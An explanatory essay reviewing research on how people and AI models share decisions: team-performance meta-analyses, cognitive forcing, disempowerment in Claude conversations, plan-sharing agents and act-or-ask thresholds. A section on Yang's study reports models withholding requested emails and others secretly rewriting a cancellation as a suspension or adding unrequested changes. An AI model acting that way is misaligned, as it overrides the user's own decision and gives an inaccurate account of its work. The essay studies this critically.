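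That average covers two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for several tasks and shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

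Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. For example, someone who identifies birds correctly four times out of five can often tell when a suggestion is wrong, while someone who can barely spot a fake review has little basis for judging suggestions and tends to reject good ones along with bad ones.

The type of task mattered too. Pairs showed a performance loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference.

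Most of these experiments predate the spread of chatbots. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The analysis draws on 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The first figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

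Many of these experiments tested models weaker than the ones people now use, because peer review takes time. The 2024 results suggest that as models overtake people at more tasks, letting the person make the final decision would lead to larger losses compared with using the AI alone, at least on tasks with a right answer. This comparison leaves out any value people place on deciding for themselves.

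### Making people think before they accept

Designers have tried to get people to examine advice more carefully, for example by adding explanations, but explanations often fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out unaided.

Cognitive forcing is a stronger measure. The term comes from medicine and covers checklists, pauses and other devices that interrupt a quick judgement and make the person reason about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the ordinary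 designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds before they could see them.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time. Designs that forced people to stop and think reduced this to 48 per cent and raised correct choices from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI chose correctly on 49 per cent of the same questions, so wrong suggestions still did harm even with the forcing designs.

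Forcing made little difference to overall accuracy. Participants identified the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing, 56 per cent with the ordinary designs and 42 per cent without AI. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it probably reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much worse it is to accept a bad suggestion than to reject a good one.

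Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted when the AI's suggestion was wrong. On those wrong suggestions, people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, got both the ingredient and its replacement right more often with forcing (11 per cent against 2 per cent). Other people did not improve significantly on that measure, though both groups got better at picking out the ingredient.

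Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing designs reduced the bias that AI recommendations introduced, and they were least effective for people low in need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a study at Beijing Normal University of how 1,000 students used ChatGPT. The students' general willingness to think influenced how they used it more than their wish to check its claims on a particular subject did.

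Assistants now often produce a plan and a long draft, which take more work to check than a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written, some with deliberate errors. Before the review, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

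The people who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered changed steps accepted it most often, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions. But the only significant difference was between those two groups, and neither differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. In a further analysis that accounted for differences between participants and between tasks, questions about assumptions were even associated with lower odds of a correct review than no questions were. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that questions help at all. Participants also found the what-if questions more helpful, which is a reason not to choose a design by popularity.

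### One recommendation, several options or none

A designer could instead leave more of the decision to the user by showing several options. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 US critical care physicians in late 2025. In up to six difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physicians decided how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Some saw one recommended treatment, others two or three options to consider, and others one to three options to avoid. Each physician also handled one case without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

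The AI's advice on these cases was poor. A physician who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for physicians without AI. Yet physicians who saw the recommendation did so 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for those shown several options and 42.9 per cent for those shown options to avoid. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that physicians choose better with a recommendation than without AI.

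Physicians could still make good decisions after bad advice. The possible treatments formed a grid, with fluids along one side and drugs along the other. When the AI's single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, and these neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than those further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite proposal made physicians reconsider the case. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Only seven physicians made comments like this, so the explanation is tentative. Physicians also chose the exact treatment the AI recommended more than three times as often as they did without its advice, and they followed poor recommendations about as readily as good ones.

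Seeing several options left physicians more room for judgement but also gave them more to work out. Some found it frustrating to receive conflicting options with similar levels of confidence. Among those who were shown options to avoid, 23 said they would rather be shown what to do.

An assistant can also stay silent on some decisions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only sometimes. The AI withheld advice at random, and the advice it gave was always sound. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when it came less often, apparently because they tired of weighing constant advice against their own opinions. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less when it came less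 often.

| Design | Time and effort | Accuracy | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, after the user's own choice, or after a wait (Buçinca and colleagues) | A click, a second decision or 30 seconds | Better when the AI was wrong; no overall gain | Rated more complex |
| Questions before the review (Ghosh and colleagues) | Time to answer; no measured rise in workload | No clear gain over asking nothing | Preferred the less effective questions |
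| Several options (Sivaraman and colleagues) | More to compare | 47.9% optimal, against 56.3% with one recommendation; may be chance | Some confusion and frustration |
| Options to avoid (Sivaraman and colleagues) | The user still has to find a treatment | 42.9% optimal | Many wanted positive advice |
| Advice on some decisions only (Wolczynski and colleagues) | Less burden for self-described experts | Early signs of a gain for the same group | Experts more receptive, others less so |

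None of these designs clearly protects people's judgement without drawbacks. A 30-second wait that hardly matters when someone is choosing a pension would be intolerable before every search result, so it makes sense to save such measures for decisions where an unnoticed error would have serious consequences.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Experts can grade a choice of treatment, but when people ask an assistant whether to leave a partner or how to answer a parent, the right answer depends partly on what they value. They may well act on the reply. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

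*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

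In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead them to believe the forest is only scrubland. It might press them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. Or they might be short of time and ask it to write a public comment, and the comment might misstate their position.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the AI could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or value-laden actions. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the potential for each of these three from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the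 other two was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 conversations a day.

The rates were much higher for personal subjects. When moderate cases are included, about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. In one recurring pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, and the AI gave them the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending.

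Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 0.048 per cent of conversations showed a user adopting a distorted belief, and 0.018 per cent showed one acting against their values. Some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret what they did would not go back and tell the chatbot.

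Users nevertheless tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell well below average when users had visibly acted or judged against their own values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. People seem to notice more readily when they have sent a message they regret than when they have formed a false belief.

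This is a problem for companies that use user ratings to train models, because they could reward harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Choosing replies by its scores did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. That is less alarming than the user ratings, but this ordinary training signal still did not correct the problem.

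The rates are rough estimates. Claude's grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but there were only four levels, so a grader could often confuse moderate with severe and still reach that figure. The ratings do not show whether the same users would have liked a more careful reply even better. A conversation could also count as having disempowerment potential even when the user had good reasons for handing over the decision.

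### Deciding to follow advice

Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not disempowering in itself. They also do not count every lost skill as a loss of power, since a person who relies on GPS can do without navigating by the stars. Someone who knows that an assistant is better than they are at a task may decide to follow its advice, and that decision can be fully their own. Ryan and Deci's account supports this view, because in it autonomy depends on whether a person endorses an action, not on whether they thought of it unaided. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, a person who always followed the AI would have been right 73 per cent of the time, while the pairs of people and AI were right 69 per cent of the time. Overruling the AI made people less accurate overall, which worked against their goals if they wanted to catch fake reviews.

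This argument works only if the person has good grounds for thinking the advice is better. Their own confidence is a poor guide, since the chatbot in the puzzle experiments raised it even when the advice was wrong. A system's average performance can also mislead. Using the records of 6,928 patients, Sivaraman and colleagues estimated that their sepsis model's recommendations were better overall than the treatments clinicians had chosen, but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, where physicians would most want help. A physician who followed the model because of its overall record would have trusted it too much for those patients. Deference therefore requires calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand.

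Better advice is harder to define on questions of value. An assistant may know more than its user about divorce law, but whether to divorce also depends on what the user wants from a marriage. People give some weight to the reasons behind moral advice. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants first compared AI advisers' decisions and reasons, then chose advisers for new tasks without seeing how the advisers would handle them. When making that choice, their preferences shifted towards advisers that had recommended decisions in line with their own values. This is a reasonable way to stay true to those values, but it makes the adviser less likely to change the person's mind. Participants were also more likely to refuse AI altogether when it would act for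 them than when it would only advise on the same task.

Users can set out their own ideas before asking an assistant for advice. Boudreaux told RAND that he does this because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him. He can still follow its advice, but he will know whether it changed his mind.

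## When the user and the assistant share a plan

A person who only takes advice still has to do the work. If the work is long, they may prefer to agree on a plan with the assistant and divide the steps, which makes them a collaborator or a consultant on the scale of user roles. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed this kind of partnership in 1960 in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. At the time, people had to formulate a problem completely before giving it to a computer, then wait for the answer. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The computer would print a sheet of numbers twenty feet long that only suggested a tactic to explore, and the battle would be over before the second step of planning began.

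Licklider wanted a "very close coupling" of person and machine. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) recounts that he hoped people would think with a computer as they do with a colleague whose skills supplement their own. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. When he recorded his own working hours, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as looking things up and plotting graphs.

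Current agents can also propose hypotheses and evaluate results, so a designer can no longer divide the work based only on what a computer can do. Licklider's division also doesn't cover how the person and the computer keep track of each other once they start.

### What each party needs from the other

Coactive design deals with this second problem. Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed the method for teams of people and robots and set it out in a 2014 paper, *Coactive Design*. The designer breaks a task into steps and works out who could do each one and who could help. The designer then considers what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and how each must be able to direct the other. Directing includes giving orders, making suggestions and pointing out something the other has missed.

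Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a shuttle to work, which includes choosing a seat. The agent could choose the seat alone, but the employee may care where they sit.

| | What the employee needs | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | To see the free seats and the one the agent has selected | To detect that the employee has changed the selection |
| Predict | To know that the agent will stop before it pays | To know whether the employee wants to choose the seat |
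| Direct | A way to pick another seat or rule out the back row | A way to ask for a preference or for payment details |

If the employee picks a different seat and the agent cannot detect the change, it may switch back to its own choice or pay for the wrong seat. The designer therefore has to give the agent a way to find out what the employee did, even though either the employee or the agent could have chosen the seat alone.

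### Drafting a plan and dividing the steps

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, a document editor in which scientific researchers plan and work with an agent. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent suggests several plans. The researcher chooses one, which appears in the document as a list of steps. They can rewrite, add or delete steps, and a switch on each step assigns it to them or to the agent. If an edit makes later steps pointless, the agent replaces them.

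The researcher can run the whole plan or one step at a time, and the agent stops when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher. They can also correct the agent's work before the next step uses it, for instance by deleting irrelevant papers from a list and adding ones the agent missed. If a result gives them a new idea, they can change the plan and run part of it again.

Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, with the same model and search tools, to work on questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3), but their ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. They spent 34 per cent of the session just inspecting output with Cocoa, compared with 54 per cent with the chat window. They did not rate Cocoa's results as more useful, though a study this small could miss a modest difference. The study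 is therefore better evidence that people felt able to steer the agent than that steering improved the work.

In the laboratory, most participants gave every step to the agent, some because they were curious about what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, "so I don't trust the agent". This division of labour is close to Licklider's, but these researchers chose it step by step and could change it. A doctoral student whom Feng and colleagues interviewed before building Cocoa had another reason to keep some work. Reading and tinkering gave the student ideas, so "the process is as helpful as the final result".

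### Handing over control

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that allows handover, the passing of control over a task, both from agent to user and from user to agent. The agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. It first drafts a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before work begins. As it works, the agent repeatedly checks whether the plan still fits, and if it doesn't, drafts a new one for the user to approve.

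The user can watch the agent's web browser and take over by clicking in it. The agent then stops, and the user sees a message that they are in control and should tell the agent about any changes. In the same paper's shuttle example, the employee takes over to pick a different seat, then lets the agent continue. The agent can also hand a step to the user. The software treats the user as another member of a team of agents, with a written description of what they can do, such as solving the puzzles websites use to block bots.

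Twelve people tested the prototype for an hour, running three tasks at once. They ordered a pizza, collected tuna recipes and worked out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. They often edited the plans beforehand, usually to add personal preferences. Ten of them also tried to change something while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Two struggled to return to a task they had left running, and one of them could not easily tell what the agent had done in the meantime. In coactive design terms, the first problem concerns directing the agent and the second concerns observing it. Four people asked for a way to correct a completed step and rerun the task from there, which Cocoa provides.

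Mozannar and colleagues also replaced the user with a language model and gave the agent 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Alone, the agent answered 30.3 per cent correctly. It answered 51.9 per cent correctly with a simulated user who had extra information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it. The agent asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks, but the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18 per cent, so an unknown part of the gain came from the user's own answers. A more capable simulated user without the extra information raised the score to 42.6 per cent.

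### Working at the same time

In *Collaborative Gym*, a test environment from Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), the person and the agent can work at the same time instead of handing control back and forth. When they plan a trip, each has a private search window and both can edit the itinerary. The software notifies the agent whenever the itinerary changes or the user sends a message. The agent can respond, continue with its own work or wait, and the user does not have to wait for a reply before writing again.

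In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with an agent to plan trips, analyse tables of data or write the related-work section of a research paper. They preferred the joint result to one an agent produced alone in 86 per cent of comparisons for travel, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for related work. The agent working alone had only the original request, so part of this advantage probably came from wishes that users expressed later. People writing about related work often had firm ideas about how to organise the papers and had to instruct the agent step by step. They rated the experience 3.06 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for data analysis.

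Coordination often broke down. Communication failed in 65 per cent of the sessions, for instance when an agent worked on something without telling the user or did not report that it had finished. In 40 per cent, the agent lost track of the situation, sometimes repeating a question the user had already answered. These agents ran on models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

In a separate test with simulated users and a limit of 30 steps, agents that had to collaborate often completed fewer tasks than agents working alone. The best collaborative agents produced better results on the tasks they completed, but those scores leave out unfinished tasks and so may overstate the benefits of collaboration.

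To find out whether simultaneous work was itself an advantage, Shao and colleagues asked professional travel planners and data analysts to use the same agent with and without enforced turns. In each profession, 70 per cent preferred to work without turns. One participant said the agent "started working like a real teammate" and that they could step in at any time. This is an early result, with only 20 people in each profession, but it fits the Cocoa and Magentic-UI studies, where participants wanted to intervene when they saw a reason to.

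### Good plans and plausible wrong ones

The users in these tests often had preferences or information that the agent lacked. People also share plans with agents hoping to catch mistakes, and *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well they catch them. The study divided 248 people among four conditions. In one, the agent planned and carried out six everyday tasks by itself. In the others, people could edit the plan, supervise its execution, or do both. People editing the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps, and those supervising its execution could approve each action, comment on it or replace it with their own. The actions took place in a simulation, and participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and correct result.

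The agent's initial plan was good for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three. The table shows the percentage of correct results.

| Task | Agent's plan | User not involved | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set and change alarms | Good | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Book flights | Good | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
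| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |

When the plan was good, users' edits tended to make it worse. Ratings of plan quality fell for all three tasks, and the alarm task also had significantly fewer correct results. Supervising the execution helped with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Users could correct this by comparing the itinerary with the instructions, but most did not.

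Among the flawed plans, editing clearly helped only with the currency exchange. The agent could carry out only one action per step, but its plan put two transactions into a single step, so it skipped one. A few of the people who could edit the plan split the step. Those who could intervene only during execution couldn't add the missing step, and none of them got a correct result. For the credit card and the repair, the differences between conditions could be due to chance.

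Most people did not notice the flaws in the plans. Among those who could not edit the plans, no more than 21 per cent distrusted any of the flawed plans, and being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Taking part in planning also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and lowered people's confidence in the plan.

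The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed. A better model would write fewer flawed plans, so users would have less to repair and more chances to make a good plan worse. The currency result also depended on a rule about steps that participants had just learned in a tutorial. A user is therefore more likely to improve a plan by adding what only they know, such as a preference or a constraint, than by looking for faults in a plan that reads well. Checking the agent's choices during execution seems a better use of their attention, provided they can still change the plan. He and colleagues did not let participants change the plan once execution had begun, and they recommend more flexible systems that do.

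### Changing direction in a long conversation

A shared plan also has to change when the user changes their mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) examined whether an assistant will follow a new instruction that contradicts a long conversation. Six models each held ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. In some conversations, the executive defended the decision or wavered over it, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others, the executive came to regret the decision but then asked for an announcement that ruled out Alex's return.

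The models wrote a usable message in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages, so the earlier conversation made them less likely to comply. Even among the 197 usable messages, 71 contained changes the executive had not requested, such as added apologies.

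In another scenario, a founder talked through the problems of taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one saying the plan to go public was only paused or delayed.

Yang then tested how such responses affect people, using a scripted assistant and 360 participants. Each participant managed a fictional investment in a start-up and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. After a major backer withdrew money, participants decided to pull out and asked for a letter cancelling the investment. When the assistant wrote that letter, 53 of 60 people sent it. When it instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't mention the change, 45 of 60 sent that letter and 7 sent a cancellation. Participants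 rated this assistant barely higher than the obedient one for questioning their decision.

When the assistant openly reopened the decision, 47 to 60 per cent of users sent a letter, depending on how it did so, but every letter was the cancellation they had requested. When the assistant asked permission before offering a view, a similar share, 61 per cent, sent a letter.

Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension, and the other 11 still wanted to cancel. The substitution result needs careful interpretation because many people did not hold firmly to a decision about imaginary money. Even with the obedient assistant, 43 per cent ended up preferring suspension. Participants also could not edit the letter themselves, although most email programs would let them. The experiment still shows that a person can approve a document that does not carry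 out the decision they asked for.

An assistant may have good reason to question a sudden reversal. The simulated executive gave no explanation, and a human colleague might well have asked for one. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) lists challenging one another as a feature of successful collaboration. But an assistant that secretly substitutes something else takes the decision away from the user, who could have answered an open challenge. Yang recommends that an assistant disclose, outside the document itself, any important departure from the instruction and get explicit approval for it.

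Users sometimes want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn the architecture themselves. When they later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The founder and the executive, by contrast, had never asked the assistant to hold them to their earlier views.

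### Is "collaboration" the right word?

Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects to describing work with AI as collaboration. The word means labouring together, and he argues that much of the labour AI contributes comes from people who label training data, often for very low pay in poorer countries. In his view, calling the system a collaborator gives it the credit for their work. He would call AI a tool, since people don't say that a carpenter collaborates with a hammer.

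Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, read his essay as also objecting that the word can attribute agency to systems whose decisions people absorb but do not help to make. Their own interviews with 16 workers include a clear example, in which bank staff had to explain loan refusals to customers although an automated system had made the decisions. Calling those employees the system's collaborators would suggest that they had a say in those decisions.

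One reply is that results matter more than what the AI is. According to *The Workflow as Medium* (2025), a collaboration is real in the ways that matter for creative work if the team adapts as it goes and produces something neither party could have made alone. The second condition does little to answer Sarkar, because a carpenter and a hammer also produce what neither could alone. A team can also meet that condition regardless of who made the decisions.

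It is better to use the word only where the person has a real part in the decisions. Whether they do depends on their behaviour as well as on the system. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, concludes that the relationship is not fixed by the task and that users shape it by how they behave. A researcher who uses Cocoa to discard half the papers an agent found and rewrite the next step has helped decide the project's direction. Someone who accepts a faulty currency plan because it looks fine has left the decision to the agent, even though they could have edited the plan, an option the bank employees did not have.

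On this view, "collaboration" accurately describes some uses of an agent, and the objection that agents absorb users' decisions applies to the rest. Sarkar's complaint about credit still stands, because giving users a larger part in the plan doesn't credit the people who labelled the data.

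## When an assistant should act, ask or wait

Sharing a plan with an assistant doesn't determine when the assistant should speak up. Magentic-UI's agent rarely asked for help, while agents in Collaborative Gym sometimes repeated questions the user had already answered. An assistant that can start something on its own has to choose whether to act, ask or wait.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research offered one method for deciding whether an assistant should act, ask or wait. He tried to combine the two sides of the debate between Shneiderman and Maes in a mixed-initiative arrangement, where either the user or the system may start an action or a question. Horvitz complained that software agents guessed badly at what users wanted, took little account of the drawbacks of acting, and chose poor moments to act. Users also had few ways to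 guide the agents or improve on their results. His twelve principles included that a system should account for its uncertainty about the user's goals, that users should be able to start or stop it easily, and that it should do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure.

### The LookOut calendar assistant

Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for them to edit and save. Its first training set was about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from whether the user turned to the calendar after reading a message.

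Much of LookOut's design limited the harm of a wrong guess. If LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the most likely week instead. In one mode, an animated character asked questions aloud, and if the user was too busy to reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could also switch to manual mode, in which LookOut acted only when they clicked its icon.

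LookOut also waited to offer help until the user had probably finished reading the message. It based the wait on Horvitz's records of how long several users spent on a message before they turned to scheduling. This time grew with the length of the message and then levelled off.

### A threshold for acting

LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that the user wants an action. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains b if the user wants it and loses c if they do not. The expected gain from acting is therefore p × b − (1 − p) × c, which is positive when

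p > c ÷ (b + c)

Suppose an email proposes a meeting on Tuesday at ten, and an assistant could send an invitation to everyone in the conversation. The values below are invented.

| | User wants the invitation | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | 10 | −20 |
| Leave a draft | 10 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 10 |

Compared with doing nothing, sending a wanted invitation gains 10 − 4 = 6, and sending an unwanted one loses 10 − (−20) = 30. The assistant should therefore send it only if p, the probability that the user wants it sent, is above 30 ÷ 36, or 0.83. At 80 per cent, doing nothing still has a higher expected value than sending (5.2 against 4). Leaving a draft is far less risky because the user can delete it. An unwanted draft loses only 3, so the threshold falls to 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33, if we ignore the click needed to send a wanted one.

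The threshold also changes with the user's situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. It is lower for a rushed user, who loses more when the assistant doesn't help. For instance, if not sending a wanted invitation has a value of 1 instead of 4, the threshold for sending drops from 0.83 to 0.77.

The code editor Cursor uses a version of this rule to decide when to suggest a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how to train a model to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. In simplified form, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion. In the simplified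 version, b = 0.75 and c = 0.25, which gives a threshold of 0.25. The threshold can be this low because ignoring a suggestion takes little effort. The model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of help because a model can also raise it by suggesting only short, obvious edits.

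### Asking first

The assistant could also ask, "Shall I send the invitation?" Suppose the question takes time and attention worth 1.5 to the user, who always answers it correctly. The assistant then does the right thing in either case, so asking is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 whatever p is.

If k is the loss from asking the question, asking is better than doing nothing when p is above k ÷ b, which is 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25. Asking is better than acting when p is below 1 − k ÷ c, which is 0.95 for sending and 0.5 for drafting. The table adds three variations.

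| Situation | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | p below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| Draft | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Send, but the user can recall it (an unwanted one is worth 4) | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| Send, while the user is concentrating (a question costs 3) | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Draft, while the user is concentrating (a question costs 3) | below 0.33 | never | above 0.33 |

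Making an action easier to reverse lowers only the upper bound, so the assistant can act without asking at a lower level of certainty. A more disruptive question raises the lower bound and lowers the upper one. Once the disruption exceeds bc ÷ (b + c), which is 5 for sending and 2 for drafting, asking is never worthwhile. Interrupting someone's concentration to ask whether they want a draft is therefore worse than leaving them one.

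Real answers are less reliable than the one in this example, especially from people who have stopped reading the questions. Horvitz's own version is more general and assigns separate values to asking about something the user wants and asking about something they don't want. LookOut let users adjust all these values or set the two bounds directly.

There are often many questions an agent could ask. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates how likely each of the user's possible intentions is. For each question, it imagines the possible answers and calculates how much better its decision would be, on average, if it knew the answer. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts when no question is worth its penalty. Suppose the assistant in the invitation example can only send or do nothing, and p is 0.6.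 Without asking, its best choice is to do nothing, which is worth 6.4. A correct answer raises that to 10, so the information is worth 3.6, more than the penalty of 1.5 for asking.

Dong and colleagues compared this method with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence passed a set threshold. The tasks were guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping online. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Unlike a confidence threshold, it takes the stakes into account, so it justifies more questions about a diagnosis worth 10 points than about an animal worth 1. But the researchers chose the penalty for each question, and an assistant in ordinary use has to guess it.

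### Where the rule breaks down

A poor estimate of p can lead the assistant to act when it should ask. Suppose it is 97 per cent sure that people want each invitation, but they want only 80 per cent of them. It will send every one without asking, which is worth 4 per invitation on average, less than half of the 8.5 it would get by asking.

The values are often unknown too. It is hard to say whether an unwanted invitation should count as −20 or −5, yet the choice moves the threshold for sending from 0.83 to 0.71. The invitation may also inconvenience the colleagues who receive it, and a calculation based only on the user's preferences leaves them out. Designers can at least learn which actions worry people most. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students gave an agent five tasks, and they most wanted it to ask before emailing a professor, which someone else would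 see and which can't be undone.

People may value making a decision themselves as well as its outcome. Suppose the user likes to choose whom to meet, so an invitation sent without asking is worth only 8 to them, even when it is the one they would have sent. Asking is still worth 8.5, so the assistant should ask before sending, however sure it is. A designer who ignores this preference will give the assistant too much freedom, and a more accurate model will not correct the mistake.

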